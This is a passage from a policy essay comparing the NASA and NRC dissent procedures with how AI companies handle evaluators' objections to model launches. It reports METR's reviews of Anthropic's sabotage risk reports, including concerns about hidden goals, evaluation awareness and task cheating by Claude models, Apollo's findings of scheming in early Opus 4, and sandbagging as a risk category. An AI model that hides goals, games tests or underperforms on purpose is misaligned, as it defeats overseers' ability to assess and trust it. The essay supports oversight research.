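NASA's Formal Dissent procedure covers decisions in its space flight projects. An interim directive that ran until December 2025 set out the rules (NASA, 2024). Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can object to a draft document through the non-concurrence process (NRC, 2020). They can challenge a position the agency has already adopted by filing a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO; NRC, 2023).

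| | NASA Formal Dissent | NRC non-concurrence | NRC Differing Professional Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Members of a project team; contractors only as far as their contracts provide | Employees who wrote, contributed to or must review the draft; no contractors | Employees and contractors |
| Who decides | The next manager up | Normally the senior manager above the person who signs the document | An office director or regional administrator, or a deputy, after a panel reports |
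| Time limit | None fixed | None fixed, but the objector should normally file within 5 working days of giving notice | A goal of 135 working days |
| Does work stop? | Not necessarily; the project manager may proceed at risk | The document normally waits for the evaluation | The NRC has already adopted the position |
| Publication | The decision goes into the project's records | Other staff can normally read the form; managers decide on public release | Managers decide on public release |
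| Appeal | Upwards, as far as the NASA Administrator | No separate appeal, but the employee can file a DPO once the document is out | Employees can appeal to the Executive Director or the Commission, with a goal of 77 working days; contractors can't |

### How NASA handles a formal dissent

A NASA team member who assesses a decision can agree with it, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. To raise a Formal Dissent, she must have a substantive disagreement and judge that the decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher managers to review.

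At NASA, a dissenter and the person she disagrees with write a joint document if there is time. It gives the facts they agree on, both positions with reasons and likely effects, and their recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an emergency they may present the case orally, with every affected organisation represented, and write it up later. The manager records a decision and gives it to the dissenter, who can appeal if she is unhappy with the outcome or the process. The director of a NASA centre can ask for the case to reach the top of the agency faster.

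NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, written for an earlier version of the process, explains that even if the two sides can't settle their dispute, they still present it efficiently to the next manager. A joint document could also have helped Thiokol's engineers because both sides could have agreed that no shuttle had flown with O-rings below 53°F and that nobody knew how well the rings would spring back at the predicted launch temperature of 26°F. Those facts alone don't show that the launch was unsafe, but they make it hard to claim that the evidence showed it was safe.

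NASA's standard of evidence is less helpful to someone with an unproven concern. In 2020 NASA stopped calling the process "Dissenting Opinion" because "opinion" implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data, and NASA expects any dissent to include data. The data don't have to be proof, and Boisjoly did have some. But a manager could use this expectation to turn away someone who has noticed a gap in the tests but has no results for what the tests missed.

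NASA also has engineering, safety, and health specialists, called Technical Authorities, who do not answer to the project manager. NASA tries to fund them so that projects can't use the money to influence them, although a project manager must agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority. They also guide dissents through the process, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). When a decision leaves some risk to safety, the Technical Authorities responsible must formally concur on its technical merits. If people's lives are at risk, those people or their official representative must also consent. The project can't treat silence as approval in either case. An AI launch has no obvious equivalent to this consent, since a company can't ask millions of users to accept a risk that most of them have never heard of.

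At NASA, a dissent doesn't automatically halt work. If a Technical Authority and a project manager disagree, NASA prefers to settle the matter before the project carries out the decision. The manager may go ahead if that seems best for the project, but must tell the next level up on both sides. *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a NASA training presentation, mentions that safety staff have had separate powers to suspend work.

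### How the NRC handles an objection to a draft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) circulates a draft document, and the staff responsible for its content sign to show that they concur. An employee who disagrees must normally talk to her supervisor first. If they still disagree, she can file a non-concurrence, a short form that gives her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and any alternative she proposes. The NRC does not require test data, which makes it easier to object to a weak safety argument without first showing that something will fail.

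The official who runs the programme checks that the employee is eligible and may arrange a meeting with the decision-maker to settle the matter quickly. Otherwise her supervisor adds comments, and the senior manager in charge names a coordinator. The coordinator summarises the employee's concerns and sends her the summary to correct, so that the agency responds to the concerns she raised. If she has asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator explains the agency's position in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. If the agency does nothing, it must record why.

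The form goes back to everyone whose concurrence the document needs, and anyone who has already signed may withdraw. At Thiokol, by contrast, the managers who reversed the recommendation never asked the engineers whether they agreed. The document can normally go out only after the manager has signed the form. Anyone who needs to issue it sooner must first coordinate with the director of the NRC's Office of Enforcement.

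The employee therefore can't veto the document, but she can normally delay its release until a senior manager has considered her objection, without having to prove she is right. A company that thinks it unreasonable to stop a launch over a tester's unease might still accept a duty to answer the tester before launching.

The process has weaknesses. The manager who rules on the objection is usually the boss of the person who wants to issue the document, so both may be under pressure to meet the same date. That manager may also act as coordinator. An employee who wants to avoid a fight can ask the agency to remove her name from the list of people who must concur. Her supervisor must still tell the signer about her disagreement, but the agency doesn't have to answer her in writing, and the final document doesn't show that she was ever on the list.

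### How the NRC reviews a settled position

Someone who files a DPO must describe the NRC's existing position, her own view, and what she expects to happen if the agency doesn't adopt it. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. She must normally have discussed the issue informally before filing. She can keep her name from most of the people involved if a manager agrees to file for her, but the NRC doesn't accept anonymous DPOs.

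A panel, usually of three people, then reviews the issue. She can suggest members, and the panel should normally include one of the people she names. The chair normally comes from a different office from the one that will decide, and can't be her supervisor or her supervisor's supervisor. As far as possible, the agency excludes people who helped form the disputed position. The panel agrees with her on a summary of the issues, then investigates and reports. It is not allowed to consider her qualifications or possible motives. This rule would be useful at an AI company that suspects a tester of objecting for strategic reasons. An official outside the panel then makes the decision and has to give reasons.

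This process offers more independence than non-concurrence, but it is much slower. The agency aims to screen the DPO within 10 working days, attempt a quick settlement within another 10 and choose a panel within 10 more, so six weeks could pass before the panel begins. The goal for the whole process is 135 working days, or 27 weeks, and an appeal adds about 15 weeks. The agency can take longer in complex cases. If a DPO seems to involve an immediate danger to the public, senior officials can act on it at once.

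### How well the procedures work

Few NRC employees file non-concurrences. An agency poster charts the number filed each year from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that stops at 25, and the agency had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 employees during that period. The low number could mean that informal discussions settle most disputes or that people are afraid to file. The count also doesn't measure how often the objectors were right.

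A count of upheld objections would also be hard to interpret. The NRC's form lets the coordinator record that an employee accepted some changes to the document but still didn't concur. That employee has lost the argument in one sense, but her objection may have improved the document. The most useful figures would show how many objections led to a change and how many of the others later proved correct.

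The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that managers define what they expect of the process and explain this clearly to staff. The NRC later studied reprisals and the "chilling effect" on people who raise concerns, and cited that 2018 study among its reasons for revising the rules of both the non-concurrence process and the DPO programme. In a separate project, the agency collected staff complaints about the two processes and made recommendations to address the most common and important ones.

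The rules forbid reprisals and tell managers not to blame objectors for delays, but that does not show that staff feel safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* reports a survey in which 69 per cent of NRC staff were willing to use the two programmes. The group, a frequent critic of the NRC, compared this with the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where workers found serious reactor damage in 2002. Seventy per cent of workers there felt free to raise concerns with management. The NRC kept Davis-Besse shut until 2004, even after the owner had repaired the reactor, partly because the plant's safety culture was still too poor.

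The comparison is rough, because being willing to file a formal objection is a harder test than feeling free to talk to a manager. But if 69 per cent of staff were willing, nearly a third were unwilling or unsure, even though the agency's job is safety and its procedures are unusually detailed. An AI company that copied the NRC's forms shouldn't assume that its testers would use them.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends that the NRC continue to scale its response to each objection according to the safety significance of the issue. This makes sense when staff can object to administrative documents as well as reactor safety decisions. It is harder to apply to an unproven concern, because its significance may be what is in dispute. An evaluator and her manager could agree on everything the tests showed and still disagree about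 whether the gap in the tests deserves three people's time.

### Dissent printed beside the conclusion

Intelligence agencies sometimes print dissent in the same document as the conclusion. The US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected in the text that the evidence did not make a compelling case. The Energy Department's experts doubted that some aluminium tubes, an important part of that evidence, were meant for enriching uranium. Investigators later found that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

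The State Department's analysts only had to explain why the evidence that Iraq had such a programme fell short, not prove that it had none. That is often as much as an AI evaluator can do before a launch. Readers of the full estimate could see the disagreement without relying on a manager to pass it on. But nobody had to answer the dissent, and the shorter version published that month left it out. Someone summarising a launch review for the chief executive could likewise leave out a tester's dissent that appears in the main report.

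### What helps an unproven concern

Both shuttle investigations supported an independent technical line. Before Challenger, the people who decided how far to escalate the concern were also responsible for delivering the launch. Before Columbia was lost, the engineers had to persuade the managers running the mission to ask for images. The investigations are good evidence of what went wrong but weaker evidence that independence would have fixed it, because investigators study failures and rarely examine similar organisations that had no independent line and no accident. Vaughan's work also suggests that independent reviewers may not help much if they have come to accept the same risks as everyone else.

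The case for an appeal that goes past the original decision-maker is similar. Reinartz could stop the concern from reaching Aldrich because nobody else was required to tell Aldrich. NASA's current rules require the dissenter and the person she disagrees with to start by notifying managers two levels above the decision, so no single manager should be able to keep the dispute to himself. An appeal also makes it more acceptable to persist. Boisjoly testified that he respected management's right to decide after hearing an engineer, and saw no point in doing more once he had spoken. Rocha had similar scruples. Engineers like them may be more willing to go over a manager's head if the rules explicitly allow it. Still, most of this evidence comes from two disasters.

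The case for requiring a written answer to dissent rests mainly on practice. Interviews by Milliken and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for it, because some employees expected that speaking up would change nothing. But the written answer has to address the objection. Thiokol's managers wrote their reasons for launching on a notepad, and Boisjoly disagreed with some of those reasons when he heard them read out.

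The only basis for deadlines is existing practice, which is mixed. NASA sets no fixed limit for deciding on a dissent, and the NRC mostly sets goals that it can extend. The argument for a deadline is that a late answer is useless to someone who objects to a launch. But a deadline can also do harm if it leads a reviewer to give a hasty answer that makes the concern look settled.

All four features help only after the organisation has accepted the concern for review. An evaluator without data may never get her concern accepted under a rule like NASA's. The NRC's rule for drafts, which requires reasons and a possible effect on the agency's mission, suits her better.

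### When the launch is days away

AI companies release new versions much faster than the NRC resolves a DPO. GPT-4o's five major updates in its first year came about ten weeks apart. If a tester had objected to one of them and a panel had taken the NRC's full 27 weeks, OpenAI could have released two more before the panel answered. The panel might then be judging a model that nobody used any more. A slow review could still be worthwhile for a concern about the company's testing methods, which often stay the same from one version to the next.

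Independent review is also harder to arrange quickly. The people who know a new model well enough to judge the concern may be the ones who built or tested it, while an outsider needs time to learn about the model and permission to see the evidence. Competition adds pressure too, because an AI company may fear losing customers with each week of delay, whereas the NRC has no rival regulator that might approve a reactor first.

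A company could use a shorter version of these procedures. On the first day, the tester and the test lead would write a page of agreed facts, including what nobody had tested. Someone from another team would then spend two days checking whether the evidence supported the safety claim. A manager outside the launch team would answer in writing on the fourth day, leaving the fifth for an appeal. This schedule is only an example. Two days would be too short to investigate a rare or complicated fault, but the reviewer could find that a test of upset users never let them argue back, and recommend a new test or a smaller release.

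The company would have to decide what happens if nobody has answered an objection by the launch date. If the launch goes ahead, managers can defeat an objection by responding slowly, but if it has to wait, a tester can delay it by objecting at the last minute. A cut-off date would discourage last-minute objections, but it would need an exception for new information, such as the weather forecast that Thiokol's engineers heard only on the afternoon before Challenger flew.

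## How AI companies treat objections in the launch review

NASA and the NRC publish rules for dissent that specify who has to answer an objection. AI companies publish much less about what happens when an evaluator disagrees with a launch. Some of the best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has described how it reviews its safety arguments and released outsiders' criticism of them.

### Anthropic's risk reports

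Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models, describes how it guards against them and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

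Anthropic's experts draft the risk report. The company then asks staff, and usually trusted outsiders, for comments, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what it means for the company's plans to develop or release models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

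An evaluator can use this process to raise an unproven concern, because Anthropic asks about gaps as well as failures. Before the Challenger launch, Reinartz could keep the engineers' objection from Aldrich. The evaluator's comment should get further, because Anthropic's executives have promised to pass on the internal feedback even if they disagree with it.

But the board and the trust normally see the feedback only after the two executives have approved the report. When Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

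Anthropic also says it "may" use the feedback to improve the report, but it doesn't promise to answer each comment. At the NRC, an employee who objects to a draft can ask for a written evaluation of the objection. An Anthropic evaluator whose comment changes nothing might never learn whether the executives thought she was wrong or the gap was too small to matter.

Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with each new model, which makes the timing awkward for anyone who objects to a particular launch. Each report covers the models that were public on a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A model released just after the cutoff could therefore be public for about seven months before a risk report covers it.

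Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It has 30 days to do the same for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. But the policy describes the feedback steps only for full risk reports. Someone who objects to a smaller update has to rely on the ordinary launch review, and the policy contains little about that review beyond requiring the RSO to approve relevant release decisions.

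Many concerns fall outside the policy. The tester in the invented example feared that a chatbot would encourage a distressed person to stop taking medicine. That could kill someone, but Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harms on the scale of a threat to human survival or to the stability of the world. It deals with other harms through its usage policy and separate research.

### Who has to make the argument

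Anthropic has changed the evidence it requires before going ahead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In October 2024, it stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each dangerous threshold. It explained that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks. For the same reason, an evaluator might object to a model that has passed every test.

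Version 3.4 makes recommendations for the whole industry. One is that a developer whose AI systems could plausibly carry out serious sabotage should make "a strong argument" that they won't. Under this standard, a hole in the argument is reason enough for an evaluator to object. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for sabotage risk but doesn't guarantee it, and it won't commit to following all of its recommendations if competitors don't.

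Anthropic promises to delay its most capable future models until it has a strong argument that they are safe, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The same objection, backed by the same evidence, could therefore delay a launch while Anthropic is ahead and fail to delay it after a rival catches up. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

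### What reviewers said about the 2025 pilot report

Anthropic tried out this kind of report before its policy required one. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed the report, with access to evidence that Anthropic did not publish. Both endorsed the conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman similarly said that the internal team had written what was basically a critique, disagreeing with some of the framing but not with the conclusion.

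METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each objection as critical, significant or minor. A critical issue would probably affect the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about one of the claims but does not overturn that conclusion, and a minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. METR raised three significant issues and nine minor ones.

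Two of the three significant issues concerned what Opus 4 might do without writing it down. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't carry out complex deception without leaving signs in its written reasoning. METR thought the model might still hide a bad motive, or recognise a test, without reasoning about it in words, which would make Anthropic's alignment assessment less reliable than the report claimed. The third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the data used to train later models.

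METR had no failing result for any of these. It had no evidence that Opus 4 was hiding a motive and thought this unlikely, but it objected that Anthropic's evidence couldn't rule out a hidden motive as firmly as the report suggested.

A question from METR also led Anthropic to correct itself. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had asked about an assumption that the safety argument depended on, and an evaluator inside a company could do the same before a launch.

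METR also asked to interview Anthropic staff who hadn't seen the company's answers, so it could compare those answers with what employees believed. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, but interviews like this would let employees contradict an official answer without having to start a dispute.

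An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, about twice as many as the final version. Anthropic dealt with some by revising its report and others by giving METR more information. Anthropic also checked the review for confidential material before publication, but METR reported that this check did not change the review's conclusions or tone.

Bowman and colleagues didn't accept every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they decided to publish without waiting for consensus. They also couldn't agree on a precise probability of catastrophe because, as Anthropic (2025) explained, nobody understood the possible routes to it well enough.

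Publishing was reasonable. Opus 4 was already in public use, so waiting would have delayed the information without protecting anyone. The same choice would need a stronger justification before a launch, when the company can still hold the model back and more time might settle an objection.

### METR's disagreement over Claude Opus 4.6

METR's main dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about whether evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought it had largely dealt with the problem because it generated new test scenarios for each run and could adapt them when the model did something surprising.

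METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rejects that answer. New scenarios prevent a model from relying on memorised ones, but METR expected that the model could tell that even these were artificial. METR therefore thought the results would not be very informative until someone measured how often the model recognised a test and how this affected its behaviour. It marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the assessment.

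This doubt weakened the argument in Anthropic's report that three of the eight routes to catastrophe added little risk. The three were deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoned training data and sabotage of decisions inside governments. METR still mostly agreed with the report about each route.

METR had also found 19 attempts at its own tasks in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. Cheating on a software task doesn't show that a model has a dangerous plan, but it makes it harder to claim that training has produced an honest model. METR classed this as a minor issue.

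Anthropic told METR privately about problems with one of its experiments on covert sabotage. The model had probably performed worse than Anthropic reported, which was mildly reassuring because a higher score meant more skill at sabotage. But the disclosure also made METR slightly more likely to expect errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A launch reviewer could likewise lose some trust in the tests even while becoming less worried about the model.

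METR's criticism came too late to affect the launch of Opus 4.6, because the model was already public when METR began its official review on 11 February 2026. Anthropic had planned to publish its sabotage report shortly after the release. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, received a revised report on 3 March and finished its updated review the next day.

After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It published its reviews of both versions and listed the objections it had removed, so readers can see what the reviewers first thought. One removed objection, from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for the February version, was that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning as a source of bad goals, although other stages of training could produce them too. METR recommends the February review because it covers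 the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's whole review because the two were still trying out the process. It did not use the veto, and it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if none appeared. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants the company to control only the removal of sensitive information in future reviews.

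The RSP promises more freedom to formal external reviewers. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. However, Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits information that outside researchers need to judge the risk. Even then, the reviewers may receive the report a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their objections could again arrive after the decision.

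### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI reviews severe risks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision, as The Decoder reported when the 2025 version came out.

The framework also includes research categories for dangers that OpenAI doesn't yet understand well or can't test properly. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging has a recognised category for her concern, though she may have no good test for it.

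OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in the summer of 2026. In July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework after concluding that Astra might have reached its critical level for cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company described its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach. OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework when it confirmed Astra's critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the announcement of the framework's 2025 version.

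OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the process after that summer's changes. A model must pass a safety review before OpenAI's employees may use it for practical work, and another before its public launch. The first review gives evaluators a chance to object well before the launch. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Safety cases should help an evaluator with an unproven concern, because she can say which claim in the safety case she doubts.

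It is less clear when her objection would reach SAG. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to take its completed investigation to both bodies. A promise like that would help an evaluator more before a launch.

Outsiders also can't see how divided SAG is, and any disagreement among its members about Astra has not become public. A unanimous recommendation to launch is different evidence from one backed by a narrow majority, and the minority's reasons could help an embedded assessor decide what to examine next. OpenAI could publish those reasons without naming anyone, much as the State Department's objections appeared beside the main judgement on Iraq.

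An evaluator also needs to know which team handles her concern. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. Dividing the work could bring risk assessment closer to the people who build the models, but it could also leave no team responsible for a concern that spans two of them.

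### No rule or no public rule

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published safety frameworks. The 2025 versions dealt mainly with dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the approval of releases. None set out a public procedure requiring a launch review to record and answer an evaluator's dissent.

The companies may still have such procedures internally. Anthropic, for example, updated its policy on reporting breaches of the RSP in February 2026 but didn't publish the update until 24 March, so for several weeks employees had rules that outsiders couldn't read.

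An evaluator who knows about an unpublished rule can cite it when a manager doesn't reply. But outsiders can't check whether the company followed it, and people at other companies can't learn from it. If there is no rule, whether she gets an answer depends on the manager's goodwill. To find out which situation applies, a journalist or regulator could ask the company for its procedure and the number of objections it handled in the past year.

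### Three objections with different evidence

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for severe risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. Some staff felt pressured to hurry and thought the process had failed. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

This concern was about the process, so a launch reviewer could have investigated it without running the model, by asking when each test finished, which checks the team had shortened and whether the results arrived before the decision. The remedy might have been a few more days of testing or a public list of the remaining work.

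Apollo Research had stronger evidence when it advised Anthropic in 2025 against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had often schemed and deceived in Apollo's tests. Anthropic disclosed the advice in the model's system card and released a later version after more training. Apollo had objected to the early version, so the later release doesn't by itself show that Anthropic ignored the warning.

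Still, further training might have removed the deception or only taught the model to hide it. During its pilot review, METR asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of Opus 4 and how the company had dealt with it. Anthropic provided evidence, and METR also received permission to speak to Apollo about what Apollo had observed. A second outside group could therefore examine both the original problem and the fix.

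OpenAI had its own test results when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Those results supported the concern, so nobody had to persuade the company to take an unexplained feeling seriously. In November, OpenAI named the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

In the two cases with test results, the company didn't release the version in which testing had found problems. In May 2024, staff could object only that the process was rushed, and GPT-4o launched on time. OpenAI also released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. But four cases from two companies are weak evidence for a general rule. The models and possible harms differed, and AI companies became more cautious over the summer of 2026.

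### When judgement clears a model

AI companies also use judgement to decide that a model is safe enough. Anthropic's earlier policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

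The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But METR pointed out that three had originally said this was likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but couldn't tell how much without a fuller description of it.

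It makes a great difference which answers count. Suppose each employee has a 40 per cent chance of saying yes if the model has crossed the threshold and a 15 per cent chance if it hasn't. Suppose also that they answer independently. The ratio between the chance of five yeses and 11 noes in the first case and in the second is

$$\left(\frac{0.40}{0.15}\right)^5\left(\frac{0.60}{0.85}\right)^{11}\approx 2.9$$

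If the company had put the chance of a crossing at 10 per cent before the survey, the original answers would raise it to about 25 per cent, while sixteen noes would lower it to about 0.04 per cent. The percentages are invented, and colleagues who talk to each other don't answer independently, so the real effect of either set of answers would be smaller. But a reader who saw only the final count would miss the evidence for a crossing.

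The follow-up may have been justified, because the five employees might have misunderstood the question. If they did, their later answers are better evidence than their first ones. For a fair check, the company would need to question the other 11 in the same way, because questioning only those who said yes can only lower the number of yeses.

A company that relies on its employees' judgement to clear a model can't consistently dismiss a tester's concern just because it is a judgement. It may still give her concern less weight. Sixteen people who answer the same question usually provide more information than one person who volunteers a doubt, and AI researchers know a good deal about what a junior colleague has to do. Their predictions about what better tools will make possible in three months are less reliable, because the field changes quickly.

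Anthropic didn't want to rely solely on such assessments. It had already promised to write a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain judgement. A company could treat a tester's doubt similarly, by examining the model more closely before anyone has settled whether she is right.

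METR recommended replacing the survey with tests that could set an upper limit on what a model can do. It also criticised the lack of falsifiable predictions, such as which long tasks Opus 4.6 would fail. The employees who clear a model could make such predictions for the company to score, as the tester in the invented example did with her 70 per cent. The company could also keep their first answers and record who asked them to reconsider and what changed their minds.

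## Internal reporting channels at AI companies

An evaluator whose objection goes unanswered in the launch review can take it to a reporting channel outside her management chain. These channels are usually meant for reports of suspected wrongdoing, such as fraud or harassment. An evaluator may suspect no one of wrongdoing and still worry, without proof, that a model could hurt people. She needs to know whether the channel accepts that kind of report and what the company promises to do with it.

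The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine leading AI developers and found that only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published their internal reporting policies. The index is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, and covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

### What OpenAI asks staff to report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) tells staff to speak up about something that "feels off", nearly the same words GPT-4o's testers had used. OpenAI means something that might break a law or a company policy, or that could create a serious risk to health or safety. A tester's concern about a strange new tone might not qualify on its own, but it would if the tester thought the tone could harm someone.

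OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its products, models or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, other people or society. Its examples include harmful or misleading outputs, new risks from a model's abilities, and gaps in red teaming or launch processes. A tester can therefore report a gap in testing without claiming that the model failed a test.

An evaluator doesn't have to be right about a concern, as long as she reports it in good faith. OpenAI doesn't protect people who knowingly report false or misleading information.

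OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. But staff can go at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports. Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts. The reviewers may conclude that the right people have made or are making the decision, or they may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

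This review is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation. Compliance staff don't have to decide whether the model is safe, which is sensible because they probably aren't able to. The decision to launch Challenger would have failed this check because the officials who approved it didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

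The check is less useful when decision-makers know about a concern that nobody has tested. In April 2025, OpenAI's leaders knew that some testers were uneasy about GPT-4o and had good A/B results, so a reviewer might have found them well informed. Whether they had "sufficient information" depends on whether a missing test counts as missing information, and OpenAI doesn't address that in the policy.

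OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it was, the company writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is true, and a company would get little done if every lost argument led to a complaint. But someone like Boisjoly, who already thought he should accept management's decision once he had been heard, could take this as advice to stop objecting.

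### Deadlines for misconduct only

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances. An investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved. In some types of cases, including retaliation and harassment, the company may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

OpenAI makes none of these promises in the part of the policy about AI safety concerns. It promises only that Compliance will follow up and tell the employee when its review has ended, not that Compliance will explain the outcome. It also warns that people can disagree in good faith, so not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

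An OpenAI employee who reports a fraudulent expense claim can expect an acknowledgement within two days, but one who thinks a model might endanger its users has no date by which to expect one. The company could promise to answer safety concerns before the model's launch date, even if they vary too much for a fixed timetable.

The difference also gives a tester a reason to describe her concern as misconduct. OpenAI counts "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so she would have to turn a question about a model into a suggestion that a colleague broke the rules on purpose. That would be unfair if she had no evidence of intent.

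### What Anthropic's published policy covers

Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Reporters need only a reasonable belief that a breach has occurred, but Anthropic asks them to identify the specific violation. An evaluator who is 60 per cent sure that the company skipped a step required by the RSP can therefore use this channel, while one who is 90 per cent sure that a model is dangerous can't use it unless she can point to a broken commitment.

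An investigation into a possible breach starts only if somebody files a report; an informal conversation isn't enough. Employees can therefore ask whether something counts as a breach without setting off a formal process. But an employee who tells a colleague about a problem may wrongly assume that the company is investigating it.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic's internal reporting channel as it stood when the company first published the policy that December. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), or to Anthropic's president if they were about the RSO. The RSO also approves release decisions covered by the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a complaint about such a decision may well concern the RSO. The president is more independent of the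 decision but is still a senior executive with an interest in the company's launches.

Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on the reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. This is useful for weakly supported concerns, which reach the board even if an investigator can't confirm a breach. But an update can arrive up to three months after a report, which is often too late for a launch.

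### Anthropic's other channels

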